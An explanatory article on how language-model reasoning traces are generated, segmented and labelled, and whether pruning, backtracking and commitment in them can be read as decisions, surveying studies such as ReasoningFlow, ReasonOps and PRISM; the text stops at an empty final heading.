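# Pruning, commitment and backtracking in language-model reasoning traces, and whether they can be read as decisions

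## What is a reasoning trace, and what would count as a decision in it?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. Traces range from a few lines to many pages, and most read like a person's rough work, with an idea, a calculation that turns out not to help, another idea and then an answer. Researchers call it pruning when the model drops an option, backtracking when it goes back over earlier work, and commitment when it settles on an answer. They disagree about whether such passages are decisions or only resemble the way people write about their decisions, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) described the science as "far from settled".

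### How a model writes

A language model does one thing over and over. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

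$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of word $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the four probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one word, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so the model's output becomes part of its input.

Most systems sample the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, because always picking the most probable token tends to produce generic and repetitive text. In the toy example, "all" comes up 44 times in 100 and "the" 33 times. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token even more likely, so "all" comes up 59 times in 100 at a temperature of 0.5 and 95 times at 0.1.

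Sampling is the main reason why two runs on the same question differ. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different draw near the start ("add" instead of "multiply") can change the rest of a trace several thousand tokens long. Runs can differ even at a temperature of 0, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size, which varies with the server's load, affects that order. The scores therefore change slightly with the load, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. Any single trace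 is one of many that the model could have written, and a striking passage in it may be due to chance.

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. The model holds a long list of them for every token. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes how each layer reads information from that list and adds more to it, until the final list is used to compute the scores for the next token.

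### Reasoning models and their long working text

Users could get earlier models to write a trace with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is trained to write one without such a prompt. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example, though OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the full trace. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and anyone can read its full traces and download its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

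Both companies used reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and much of the reward came from answers that a program can check. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a request for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes freely and puts its answer in a box. A short script then compares the boxed number with the correct answer, 77, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to favour the rewarded responses, and the cycle repeats, often over the same questions.

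DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, and the training procedure scored each one against its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and std is the standard deviation. Suppose that four of the 16 are right and that only correctness counts. Each right response then gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the tokens of the first kind more probable and those of the second kind less so. The actual reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for format, which meant putting the working between a pair of tags. Nothing in it scored the working itself. A response that blundered midway and still landed on the right number earned as much as a clean derivation.

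R1-Zero's average response lengthened steadily over this training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. DeepSeek-AI called this an "aha moment" and took the growth in length as a sign that the model was learning to use more thinking time. Lambert likewise ties longer outputs to better performance. If longer working more often ends in a right answer, rewarding right answers will favour length. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this kind of training spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens of a response, and that this alone pushes towards longer output, whether or not the added text improves the reasoning. Both explanations could be true, so length is poor evidence of deliberation.

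DeepSeek-AI also trained the released R1 on thousands of examples of working written in a conversational, human-like way before the main reinforcement learning, and some of the voice in its traces comes from those examples.

### An invented trace

The puzzle is to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each number exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and brackets. The trace below is an invented example, not a model's output.

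1. "I need 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8."
2. "3 × 8 = 24. That's the target already."
3. "But a 3 and an 8 are left over, and I can't work them in and stay at 24. So 3 × 8 is out." *(pruning)*
4. "Try sums. 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22. Two short, and a minus sign only makes it smaller."
5. "Wait. I've been looking for whole numbers all the way through. Dividing could give a fraction." *(backtracking)*
6. "8 ÷ 3 is 8/3, and 3 − 8/3 = 1/3."
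7. "So 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 8 ÷ 1/3 = 24, and each number appears once. Done." *(commitment)*

**Pruning** means that the model drops an option. In Passage 3 the model does this explicitly, and correctly, since no use of the remaining 3 and 8 brings the total back to 24. Pruning can also be silent. The trace never mentions 8 × 8 = 64, and a reader cannot tell from the text whether anything in the model ruled that product out or whether it never came up. Both explicit and silent pruning count here, though only explicit pruning leaves a sentence to study.

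**Backtracking** is reopening or abandoning earlier work to check it or try another way. Passage 5 abandons the sums and reopens an assumption behind them. It also drops an option, so a passage can be both pruning and backtracking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that phrases beginning with "wait" or "alternatively" often signal reconsideration in R1's family of models. But such a phrase alone doesn't show that the model changed course, or even that it backtracked. If passage 5 had read "Wait, let me add those again: 22", followed by more sums, the model would have checked its work without changing course. If it had read "Wait, this is a fun puzzle", the model would not have backtracked.

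**Commitment** is the point after which the model's favoured answer no longer changes. It is the hardest of the three to locate by reading. The full solution first appears in passage 7, but the model may have favoured it earlier, perhaps from passage 6, or from passage 1 if it had seen this puzzle in training. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) distinguishes when a model forms its answer internally from when the answer appears in the text. A model can also commit to a wrong answer, as it would have here if it had settled on 3 × 8 at passage 2 and never changed.

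### Two readings of the same text

On one reading, the trace is a record of choices in which the model tried 3 × 8, rejected it because of the leftover numbers, noticed that it had overlooked fractions, and stopped because it had found a solution. OpenAI described o1 in similar terms in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), writing that the model learns "to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to change approach when the current one is failing. A trace that fits this reading is faithful, meaning it reports what actually produced the answer.

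On the other reading, the trace is text that resembles such a record. Models learn from human writing, which includes people talking themselves through problems, so a model that predicts such writing well will produce "wait" where a person would have written it. Kambhampati and colleagues take this view, arguing that the presence of "hmm" or "aha" in a trace is little evidence that those words do for the model what they do for a person. A person says "aha" when something has just changed in their head, whereas after a model emits the token, the next run of the network differs from the last only in having one more token in its input. They object to treating traces as explanations that users can trust, but not to research into how the tokens help the model itself.

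The argument about "aha" is weaker than it looks, because everything the model writes after a token is conditioned on it, so one more token can matter a good deal. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a more balanced view, that written tokens can give a model extra steps of computation and a place to store intermediate results, but later computation may ignore them. Experiments are needed to tell which of these happens with a given "Wait".

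These two readings are not the only possibilities. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts a trace that takes part in the computation with one that rationalises an answer after the fact, but a trace can take part in the computation without being a true account of it. Writing "8/3" in passage 6 might be what allows the model to reach 1/3 and then 24, while the remark about whole numbers in passage 5 might be a stock phrase that played no part. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) similarly distinguishes a trace that is useful computation from one that is a correct derivation, and concludes that inferring a mechanism "requires counterfactual tests, not observation alone". Reading the seven passages more closely therefore will not settle which kind of text they are.

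### Four tests for a decision

A pattern in a reasoning trace is a good candidate for a decision if it recurs, depends on the state of the problem, changes what follows, and has a counterpart inside the model. All four criteria can be tested, and none requires awareness or intention. People still disagree about whether a pattern that meets all four should be called a decision.

Recurrence is the first test because a model's output is sampled, so a step can appear in a single run by chance. If a researcher runs the puzzle 100 times and the model considers 3 × 8 and drops it because of the leftover numbers in most of the runs, and does something similar with other puzzles, the pruning in passage 3 meets the recurrence test. If it happens in only one run, there is no pattern to explain. The test is easy to pass, since a habitual phrase can recur as often as a decision.

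We can detect a verbal tic by checking whether the model's use of a phrase depends on the state of the problem. If the numbers were 3, 8, 5 and 5 instead, 3 × 8 would be a good first step, because 3 × 8 + 5 − 5 = 24. A model that keeps 3 × 8 here but drops it in the original puzzle is responding to the leftover numbers, so its pruning passes this test. A model that rejects 3 × 8 in both cases fails, even if the rejection sounded sensible in the original puzzle. Similarly, "Wait" should appear more often after an error or a dead end than after a sound step, and it fails the test if it appears every few sentences regardless.

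To learn whether a passage changes what follows, a researcher has to alter or remove it. For passage 5, the model could continue 100 times from the end of the passage, and another 100 times from the end of passage 4 with the "Wait" sentences removed and the model kept from writing them again. If 70 continuations find the fraction in the first case and 20 in the second (the figures are invented), the passage made a difference. If 70 find it in both cases, the passage made no difference and fails the test. Each side needs many continuations because a single pair could differ by chance. Extra tokens may also help a model merely by giving it more steps in which to compute, so *Understanding LLM Failures* proposes, among other comparisons, a control with an irrelevant trace of the same length. If a "Wait" passage helps no more than irrelevant text of the same length, its effect doesn't come from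 its content.

An internal counterpart is something in the activations that goes with the pattern and helps to produce it. For passage 3, that might be a difference in the activations between runs that will later return to 3 × 8 and runs that will not. The pattern passes only if altering this difference makes the model more or less likely to return to 3 × 8. Detecting the difference is not enough, because a model may carry information that it never uses. The pattern also fails if researchers find only preparation for the next word and no trace of the rejected option.

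A pattern may pass some of these tests and fail others. "Wait" could recur in every run and reliably make the model check its work, yet appear just as often after correct steps as after mistakes. It would then affect the answer without being a response to an error. Silent pruning could recur and depend on the problem, but leave no sentence to remove. For example, a model might never write 8 × 8 for 3, 3, 8, 8 but try it immediately for 5, 8, 8, 8, where 8 × 8 − 5 × 8 makes 24. Any test of the pruning's effects would have to use the activations. A model might also hold its final answer in its activations from passage 2 onwards, in a form that drives what it eventually writes, while removing passages 3 to 6 would not change the result. The commitment would then have a good claim to be a decision, unlike the pruning and backtracking on the page.

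## How is a trace turned into labelled steps?

Researchers label the steps in a trace so that a program can count patterns across hundreds of traces, such as whether "Wait" comes more often after a mistake than after a sound step. They usually cut the trace into steps and give each step a label such as "calculation" or "check". Sometimes they also link each step to the earlier steps it builds on. Choices at every stage change the counts, so two studies can report different amounts of backtracking in the same text.

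### Cutting the trace

Researchers have no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026) lists four ways of cutting a trace: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at markers or signs of uncertainty that the model produces, and wherever a second language model places the boundaries. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most studies cut at blank lines, because reasoning models tend to leave one between thoughts and a program can find it. *Reasoning Jury* cuts only at blank lines that follow a full stop or similar mark, which keeps code and long derivations in one piece.

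Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, labelled the paragraphs of traces with 17 categories, and 82.2% of the paragraphs needed exactly one. When they split 100 traces into sentences instead, they got 1.63 times as many units, so counts per trace depend heavily on how the trace is split, though the main patterns stayed broadly the same. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, also split within sentences. In "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", they treat the first half as a calculation and the second as a plan.

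Splitting a trace by meaning requires a person or a language model, and language models do it unreliably. *Reasoning Jury* warns that the boundaries change from run to run and that the model may alter the text as it splits it. In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) instruct the model that its pieces, joined in order, must reproduce the trace character for character. Lee and colleagues also got altered text, as well as segments of more than 10,000 characters. They now split the trace by rule first, have a language model split it further, and use a program to align the pieces with the original.

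Some rules split traces at the same words that researchers later want to study. The program in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) splits long paragraphs at "Wait", "Actually", "Alternatively" and similar words. If someone found that many of the resulting steps open with "Wait", that would partly be due to the splitting rule.

### Labelling the steps

The easiest way to label steps is to search for keywords. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists "Wait", "hold on" and "let me check" as signs of reflection, and "Alternatively" and "another way" as signs of backtracking. But a single word can account for most of the matches. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), "wait" accounted for about 97.2% of the reflections detected in DeepSeek-R1's output. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) leaves out "wait" because it produced too many false positives.

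Stricter phrases also produce false matches. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the example of a response describing a search procedure that increases a number *k* and "check[s] again". The phrase is on the keyword list, but the model wasn't reconsidering anything. Vocabulary also differs between model families. The Qwen2.5 models often write "re-evaluate", which never appeared in the DeepSeek responses, while Llama models favour "think again". Differences in keyword counts between families could therefore reflect word choice rather than how often the models reconsider.

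The main alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that receives a list of labels with definitions and picks one for each step. A judge can detect a change of course that contains no keyword, but it can also report one that didn't happen. In one case, a model asked for a multiple of both 3 and 4 below 500 tried 496, found that 3 doesn't divide it, and moved on to 492. The judge labelled this self-reflection, although the model had dropped an option without going back over its own work. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* therefore counts a case as self-reflection only when the keywords and the judge agree.

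Agreement between the two methods can look better than it is. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, the keyword list and three LLM judges gave the same label to more than 85% of steps, whichever two one compares. But the judges saw each step on its own, without the text before it. They had little except the wording to go on, and a single step seldom shows whether the model has changed course. (The same paper also looks for categories in the model's activations, without fixing the labels first.)

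Definitions of backtracking differ too:

- *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), whose four behaviours later studies often reuse, requires the model to revise its approach explicitly after detecting an error.
- *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) asks only that the model decide to change its approach.
- *Thought Anchors* (2025) puts backtracking under "uncertainty management", together with expressions of confusion, and gives self-checking a separate label.
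- *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) separates a return to an earlier path from the start of a new one.
- In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a judge counts the instances in a whole trace and does not record where they are.

The make-24 trace shows how much this matters. The middle column below uses the keyword list from *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, and the right-hand column uses the eight labels of Pardinas and colleagues. They label the check as verification and the change of approach after a failure as backtracking.

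| Passage | Keyword list | Eight labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1. States the puzzle | other | problem setup |
| 2. 3 × 8 = 24 | other | forward reasoning |
| 3. Leftover numbers rule out 3 × 8 | other | verification |
| 4. Tries sums, reaches 22 | other | forward reasoning |
| 5. "Wait", considers fractions | reflection | backtracking |
| 6. 3 − 8/3 = 1/3 | other | forward reasoning |
| 7. Reaches 24 | other | final answer |

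The keyword list finds no backtracking, while the eight labels find one case. If passage 5 began with "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the keyword list would also find one, although the model would be doing the same thing. Passage 4 is hard to classify under the eight labels because its opening words, "Try sums", abandon 3 × 8, but the rest is arithmetic, and each step gets only one label. Splitting the passage into sentences would probably produce a second case of backtracking.

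### Linking the steps

A label can show that the model turned back, but not where it went. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore represents the trace as a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and each move between nodes is classed as calculating, verifying or backtracking. Verifying and backtracking both return to an earlier node, but only backtracking then takes a different path from it. The make-24 trace goes from the start to 3 × 8, back to the start, on to the sum of 22, back to the start again, and then through 8/3 and 1/3 to 24. This method therefore finds two cases of backtracking, while the eight labels give one and the keyword list gives none.

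Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build the trees. On make-24 puzzles, the trees scored 0.943 for shape and 0.940 for moves when compared with human annotations, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores ignore what the nodes contain, so two trees can match perfectly while describing different work. On a set of mathematics problems, people judged 81% of the trees for DeepSeek-R1's traces correct.

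In a tree, each node has only one parent, so a tree can't fully represent a step that combines two earlier results. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph instead. A small language model labels whether and how each earlier step is linked to each later one, for example by inference or repetition. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the graph alone, without the text, whether the final answer was right. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output, the classifier was correct 70.5% of the time, a small gain over 68.2% for an earlier tree method and 65.9% for trace length alone. The graphs were also nearly useless for finding false statements, since a similar classifier recognised only 7.9% of the steps that a judge had marked as hallucinated.

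### Measuring agreement

A label means little if two people working separately would assign it to different steps. The percentage of steps on which they agree is a misleading measure when a label is rare. If two annotators each mark 2 steps out of 100 as backtracking and never pick the same step, they still agree on 96% of the steps, because neither of them marked those 96.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

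$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the share of steps on which the annotators disagree, and $D_e$ is the share on which they would disagree if the same labels were assigned at random. In the example both are about 0.04, so alpha is about 0. If each annotator had marked 40 steps and they had again disagreed on 4, $D_e$ would be 0.48 and alpha about 0.92. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly treat labels with an alpha above 0.8 as reliable. Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa correct for chance agreement in a similar way.

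Annotators can agree often and still have a low kappa. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people agreed 97% of the time on whether a step of legal reasoning was present, but the kappa was 0.14. The paper attributes the low kappa to nearly all the answers being the same. That explanation is fair, but it also makes the 97% poor evidence that the annotators could tell when a step was present and when it was absent. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels behaviours linked to biased answers, dropped two labels because the judge's kappa with human annotators stayed below 0.3.

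Machine labelling is usually least reliable for rare labels. The machine labels of Chen and colleagues agree with expert labels at a kappa of 0.811 when all steps are pooled, but 0.594 when each of the 17 labels counts equally. Both figures may be too high, because the experts corrected labels that the machine had already filled in. To check whether their main results hold under human labels, Chen and colleagues compared how much more often each of four labels occurs in right traces than in wrong ones. The difference calculated from the machine labels always fell within the range estimated from the human labels. But all four ranges include zero, so the human labels alone cannot establish whether any of the four labels is more common in right or wrong traces.

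### ReasoningFlow

Lee and colleagues built the most detailed of these schemes and tested it more thoroughly than most. It has 8 labels for steps and 14 for links, and every link runs from an earlier step to a later one.

| | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Planning | announces what to do next |
| | Fact | recalls outside knowledge |
| | Reasoning | derives something new from earlier steps |
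| | Restatement | repeats the question or an earlier step |
| | Assumption | supposes something that may be false |
| | Example | gives an instance of a general idea |
| | Reflection | comments on earlier steps |
| | Conclusion | states an answer to the question |
| Links | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | how a step follows from a premise, plan, earlier statement, fact or concept |
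| | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | what leads to a plan: the next move, a check, a smaller part or an alternative |
| | positive, negative, uncertain | what a reflection expresses about a step |
| | support, attack | whether a later statement confirms or contradicts an earlier one |

Backtracking here covers only links between one plan and an alternative plan. In the make-24 trace, "Try sums" would get no backtracking link to 3 × 8, because the model calculated 3 × 8 without announcing a plan. Checks are labelled "verify", and explicit corrections are labelled "attack".

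Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in total, with two people labelling each trace. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.885 for the step labels and 0.919 for the links, where annotators decided whether each pair of steps was linked and by which type of link. These values are high for such a fine scheme, though the annotators had helped to design it. They don't measure agreement on where to divide a trace into steps, because both annotators received the same steps already divided.

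Gemini models then labelled about 247,700 steps from 1,260 traces. The traces came from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-oss-120B) and two ordinary ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct). Each model answered 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 science questions and 24 debate questions, once each at a temperature of 0. The dataset can show that a pattern recurs across questions, but not that it recurs when the same model answers the same question again.

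The machine scored an F1 of 0.865 for steps but only 0.646 for links when compared with the hand-labelled traces. F1 combines precision (the share of the machine's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the human labels that it finds). If the two were equal, an F1 of 0.646 would mean that about a third of the machine's links were wrong and that it missed about a third of the human ones. The F1 for links was 0.869 on 30 further traces where a person corrected the machine's output, but people who edit existing labels tend to leave doubtful ones unchanged. The stronger model kept failing to respond on 289 of the traces, so a weaker one, with an F1 of 0.583, labelled their links.

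### Which findings survive the labelling errors

A judge marked reasoning steps as right or wrong, and Lee and colleagues followed the links between steps forward from the wrong ones. On average across the reasoning models on mathematics and science, 79.6% of errors did not feed into the final answer, 6.0% fed into a right answer and 14.4% into a wrong one. A missing link would make an error look unused, so the researchers inspected 30 apparently unused errors by hand. Missing links explained three of them. In most of the others, the model had switched strategy or corrected itself. Even if missing links explained a quarter of all apparently unused errors, about 60% of errors would still be unused. About a fifth of the errors the judge flagged were false alarms, also too few to overturn the result on their own.

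Lee and colleagues then had GPT-5.1 relabel DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces. The share of errors labelled as unused barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%, but the share used in reaching a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share used in reaching a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%. The claim that most errors go unused is therefore solid, but the data can't establish how often a used error makes the answer wrong.

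**Similar structures.** Lee and colleagues counted triplets, such as a reasoning step joined by "verify" to a plan, and compared how often each model used each kind. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the two models' shares of each triplet, and $\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M)$ is the sum of $p \log (p/m)$ over all the triplets. Identical shares give 0. If there were only two kinds of triplet, shares of 80:20 and 70:30 would give about 0.01 with base-2 logarithms, while 80:20 and 48:52 would give about 0.08.

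The divergence was 0.010 between QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, but 0.083 between Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary models they were built from. Random labelling errors would affect all the models alike and shrink both numbers, so they are unlikely to have produced the eightfold gap. The result probably holds, although the researchers did not repeat it with a second labelling model. The traces grouped mainly by dataset, so the task mattered more than the model.

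When a reasoning model commented favourably on an earlier step, the step was right 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for uncertain comments and 45.6% for negative ones. When GPT-5.1 relabelled DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the order stayed the same but the gap between favourable and negative comments fell from 29 percentage points to 15, so the order is more reliable than the size of the gap.

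Reasoning models checked a recent step (a local check) 19.1 times per trace and a whole answer 6.1 times. It is plausible that local checks are more common, but the ratio is less certain because the automatic labeller often labelled conclusions as ordinary reasoning, which turns a check of an answer into a local check.

When a model explicitly corrected a step, the original was right 64% of the time and the correction 84%. Corrections also fed into a correct final answer more often (20% against 5%). But if each original has one correction, both steps were judged right in at least 48% of the pairs (64 + 84 − 100), even though the "attack" link between them is supposed to mean that the second contradicts or corrects the first. Probably some of these links are mistaken, or the judge missed errors in the originals. The improvement may be real, but its size depends on the least reliable labels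 in the dataset, and nobody has repeated the measurement with other labels.

The graph's links show how a reader would connect the steps, which may not be how the model used them. To compare the two, Lee and colleagues used a method from *Thought Anchors* that masks the model's attention to one step and measures how much its predictions for a later step change. On QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, this measure predicted the graph's links no better than picking the nearest earlier steps. The researchers also inspected 30 pairs of steps that had very high scores on this measure but no link in the graph, and labelling errors explained only seven of them.

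The mismatch is therefore not just noise, but the comparison favours links between nearby steps. The labelling model's instructions included a note that linked steps are usually close together, which may have led it to overlook distant links. The result also matters for the unused mistakes, because an error with no link to the answer in the text could still have affected the computation that produced the answer.

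## Which patterns recur across models and tasks?

A fixed list of labels can only find the patterns its designers thought of. The alternative is to have a program group similar passages and then name the groups. Recurrence is the first test for a decision. A pattern can recur across models, across tasks, or across repeated runs of one model on one question, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures results and not moves, notes that a system can cope with a reworded question and still be inconsistent when asked the identical question again.

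### Seven types of move

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, found seven types of move in 44,662 traces without choosing the types in advance. The traces came from 12 reasoning models in six families, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Claude and Kimi, on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning. The procedure has five stages:

1. A program takes the first three words of every sentence, skipping numbers and symbols.
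2. It keeps an opening only if it occurs in at least 100 traces and on at least three benchmarks, and if all its words are among the 2,000 most frequent in the collection. The last condition removes subject matter such as "the double bond". This leaves 5,464 openings.
3. A small language model turns each opening into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings.
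4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of groups, so that each opening sits in the group whose average is nearest.
5. The program starts a new passage at every sentence with one of these openings, and gives the passage the type of its opening.

| Type | Typical openings |
|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me check" |
| Grounding | "I need to", "looking at" |
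| Constraining | "we need to", "now we need" |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" |
| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" |

The researchers tried six to eleven groups and chose seven because an LLM judge's labels agreed best with that grouping (a kappa of 0.693, against about 0.6 for six or eight). The number depends on this judge, so it shouldn't be treated as a fact about reasoning.

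Three LLM judges then sorted 350 passages that had not been used in the grouping. They were given each type's name, description and 12 most common openings, and they were right 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Since each passage begins with such an opening, a judge could classify many of them correctly by matching words. The result shows that the types are distinguishable, but not that every passage does what its type's name suggests. In a sample trace from the paper, the closing line "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" is classified as qualifying, although it adds no caveat. There is no type for pruning, so a sentence that rejects an option is classified by its first words.

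Most passages of the backtracking type change very little. Lee, Queen and Zou had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 1,294 of them from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In 85.4% the model rechecked a single calculation, fact or claim, in 12.8% it reopened a case or sub-question, and in 1.6% it changed strategy. Passage 5 of the make-24 trace, where the model gives up on whole numbers, would count as a change of strategy. Changes of strategy that open with "Let me try" fall under another type, so the 1.6% is not the overall rate at which models change strategy.

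### Recurrence across models and across tasks

All seven types occur in all 12 models and on all eight benchmarks. The recurrence across models is stronger evidence than the recurrence across benchmarks, because the second stage had already discarded openings found on fewer than three benchmarks, and no similar filter applied to models. It also fits ReasoningFlow's finding that reasoning models resemble one another more than they resemble the ordinary models they came from.

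The proportions vary by task and model. Hypothesizing and qualifying are most common on difficult multiple-choice questions, and constraining is common in coding, where the model has to work through a specification. The Kimi models use a lot of constraining, while the Claude models and Grok-3-Mini rely heavily on grounding. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) reports a shared progression from analysis through calculation to checking. Ordinary models mostly go straight to the calculation, whereas reasoning models repeatedly move between exploring and checking.

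Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, looked for differences between reasoning models. They gave a language model two traces on the same question, written by different models under neutral codenames, and asked what distinguished them. The language model then marked which of these features appeared in other traces, and a simple classifier used the marks to predict which model had written each one. Whenever the classifier was wrong, the language model proposed more features. The classifier was right 80 to 100% of the time for pairs of models that differed strongly in size, base model or speciality, compared with 50% for guessing.

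Some of these features are easy to recognise as habits. For example, Seed-Coder, whose reasoning training used only coding data, approached 20% of the problems in a mathematics set by writing a Python function. On GPQA and competition mathematics, knowing which features were present did not separate the models well, but counting how often each occurred helped. The models may therefore use the same features on hard questions at different rates. Five runs of the procedure found similar features, although the procedure stops once it can tell two models apart and so may miss some differences.

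Which patterns seem to recur also depends on how finely researchers divide the moves. When Chen, Wu and colleagues merged their 17 labels into five, the group called "suggestion" showed no significant difference between right and wrong traces. But two of its four members, hypotheses and recalled analogies, were more common in wrong traces under the machine labels. Both also came later in wrong traces. Hypotheses, for example, appeared on average 47% of the way through wrong traces and 35% of the way through right ones. The same delay appeared on programming problems, but it was weaker in MiniMax-M2, a newer model.

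### How fixed is the order?

A Markov chain is the simplest description of order. It assumes that the probability of the next step depends only on the current one:

$$P_{ab} = P(\text{next step is } b \mid \text{current step is } a)$$

Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *PRISM*, estimated these probabilities from four small open models on four benchmarks, with a language model labelling the steps:

| Current step | Next: answer | Next: setup | Next: calculation | Next: check |
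|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.466 | 0.076 | 0.131 | 0.326 |
| Setup | 0.038 | 0.419 | 0.445 | 0.098 |
| Calculation | 0.060 | 0.079 | 0.715 | 0.147 |
| Check | 0.124 | 0.119 | 0.320 | 0.438 |

A calculation usually leads to more calculation, for example, and about a third of the steps that state an answer lead to a check. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) summarises such a table by its transition entropy:

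$$H = -\sum_a \pi_a \sum_b P_{ab} \log_2 P_{ab}$$

where $\pi_a$ is the long-run share of steps of type $a$. With four types, $H$ is 0 if the current step fully determines the next and 2 bits if all four are always equally likely. The table above gives about 1.5 bits. Someone who knew only how common each type is would face about 1.76 bits of uncertainty, so the current step helps to predict the next one, but only modestly.

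The chain also leaves out relevant history, because each step depends only on the one before it. A check follows a calculation 14.7% of the time overall, but 27.1% of the time when the calculation came after a check. Chang and colleagues found that a chain with a memory of two steps fits better. This could reflect a tendency to alternate between checking and calculating, or it could come from pooling traces that have many checks with traces that have few. In a pooled sample, a recent check makes it more likely that the trace is one with many checks, and therefore that another check will follow.

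Other researchers infer hidden states from a model's activations instead of labelling the text. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) clustered the steps of three small ordinary models into five states and found that the states followed similar paths across tasks. The method makes this result more likely because the numbers that describe a step accumulate over all the steps before it. They grow as the trace goes on, so the clustering will tend to sort steps by position, whatever they contain. The researchers named the states by reading the clusters, and the names are only a rough fit. On questions about social situations, the state called "scenario description" typically came fourth of the five.

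Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, ran stronger controls. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and fitted a statistical model that switches between a few hidden states, each with its own rule for how the activations change. In all four pairs of base and reasoning models, the reasoning model's transitions were further from random switching than the base model's. The probability of staying in the same state changed less consistently, rising from 0.70 to 0.82 for Llama-8B but hardly changing for Qwen-14B (0.78 and 0.77). Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced this probability and made the fitted model predict worse than a simpler one without switching, so the states depend on the order of the sentences.

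In most runs with reasoning models, Harrasse and colleagues needed a memory of only one state, whereas Chang and colleagues, who used text labels, needed a longer memory. One possible reason is that activations carry information about earlier steps that is lost when each step is reduced to one of four labels.

### Repeated runs of one model

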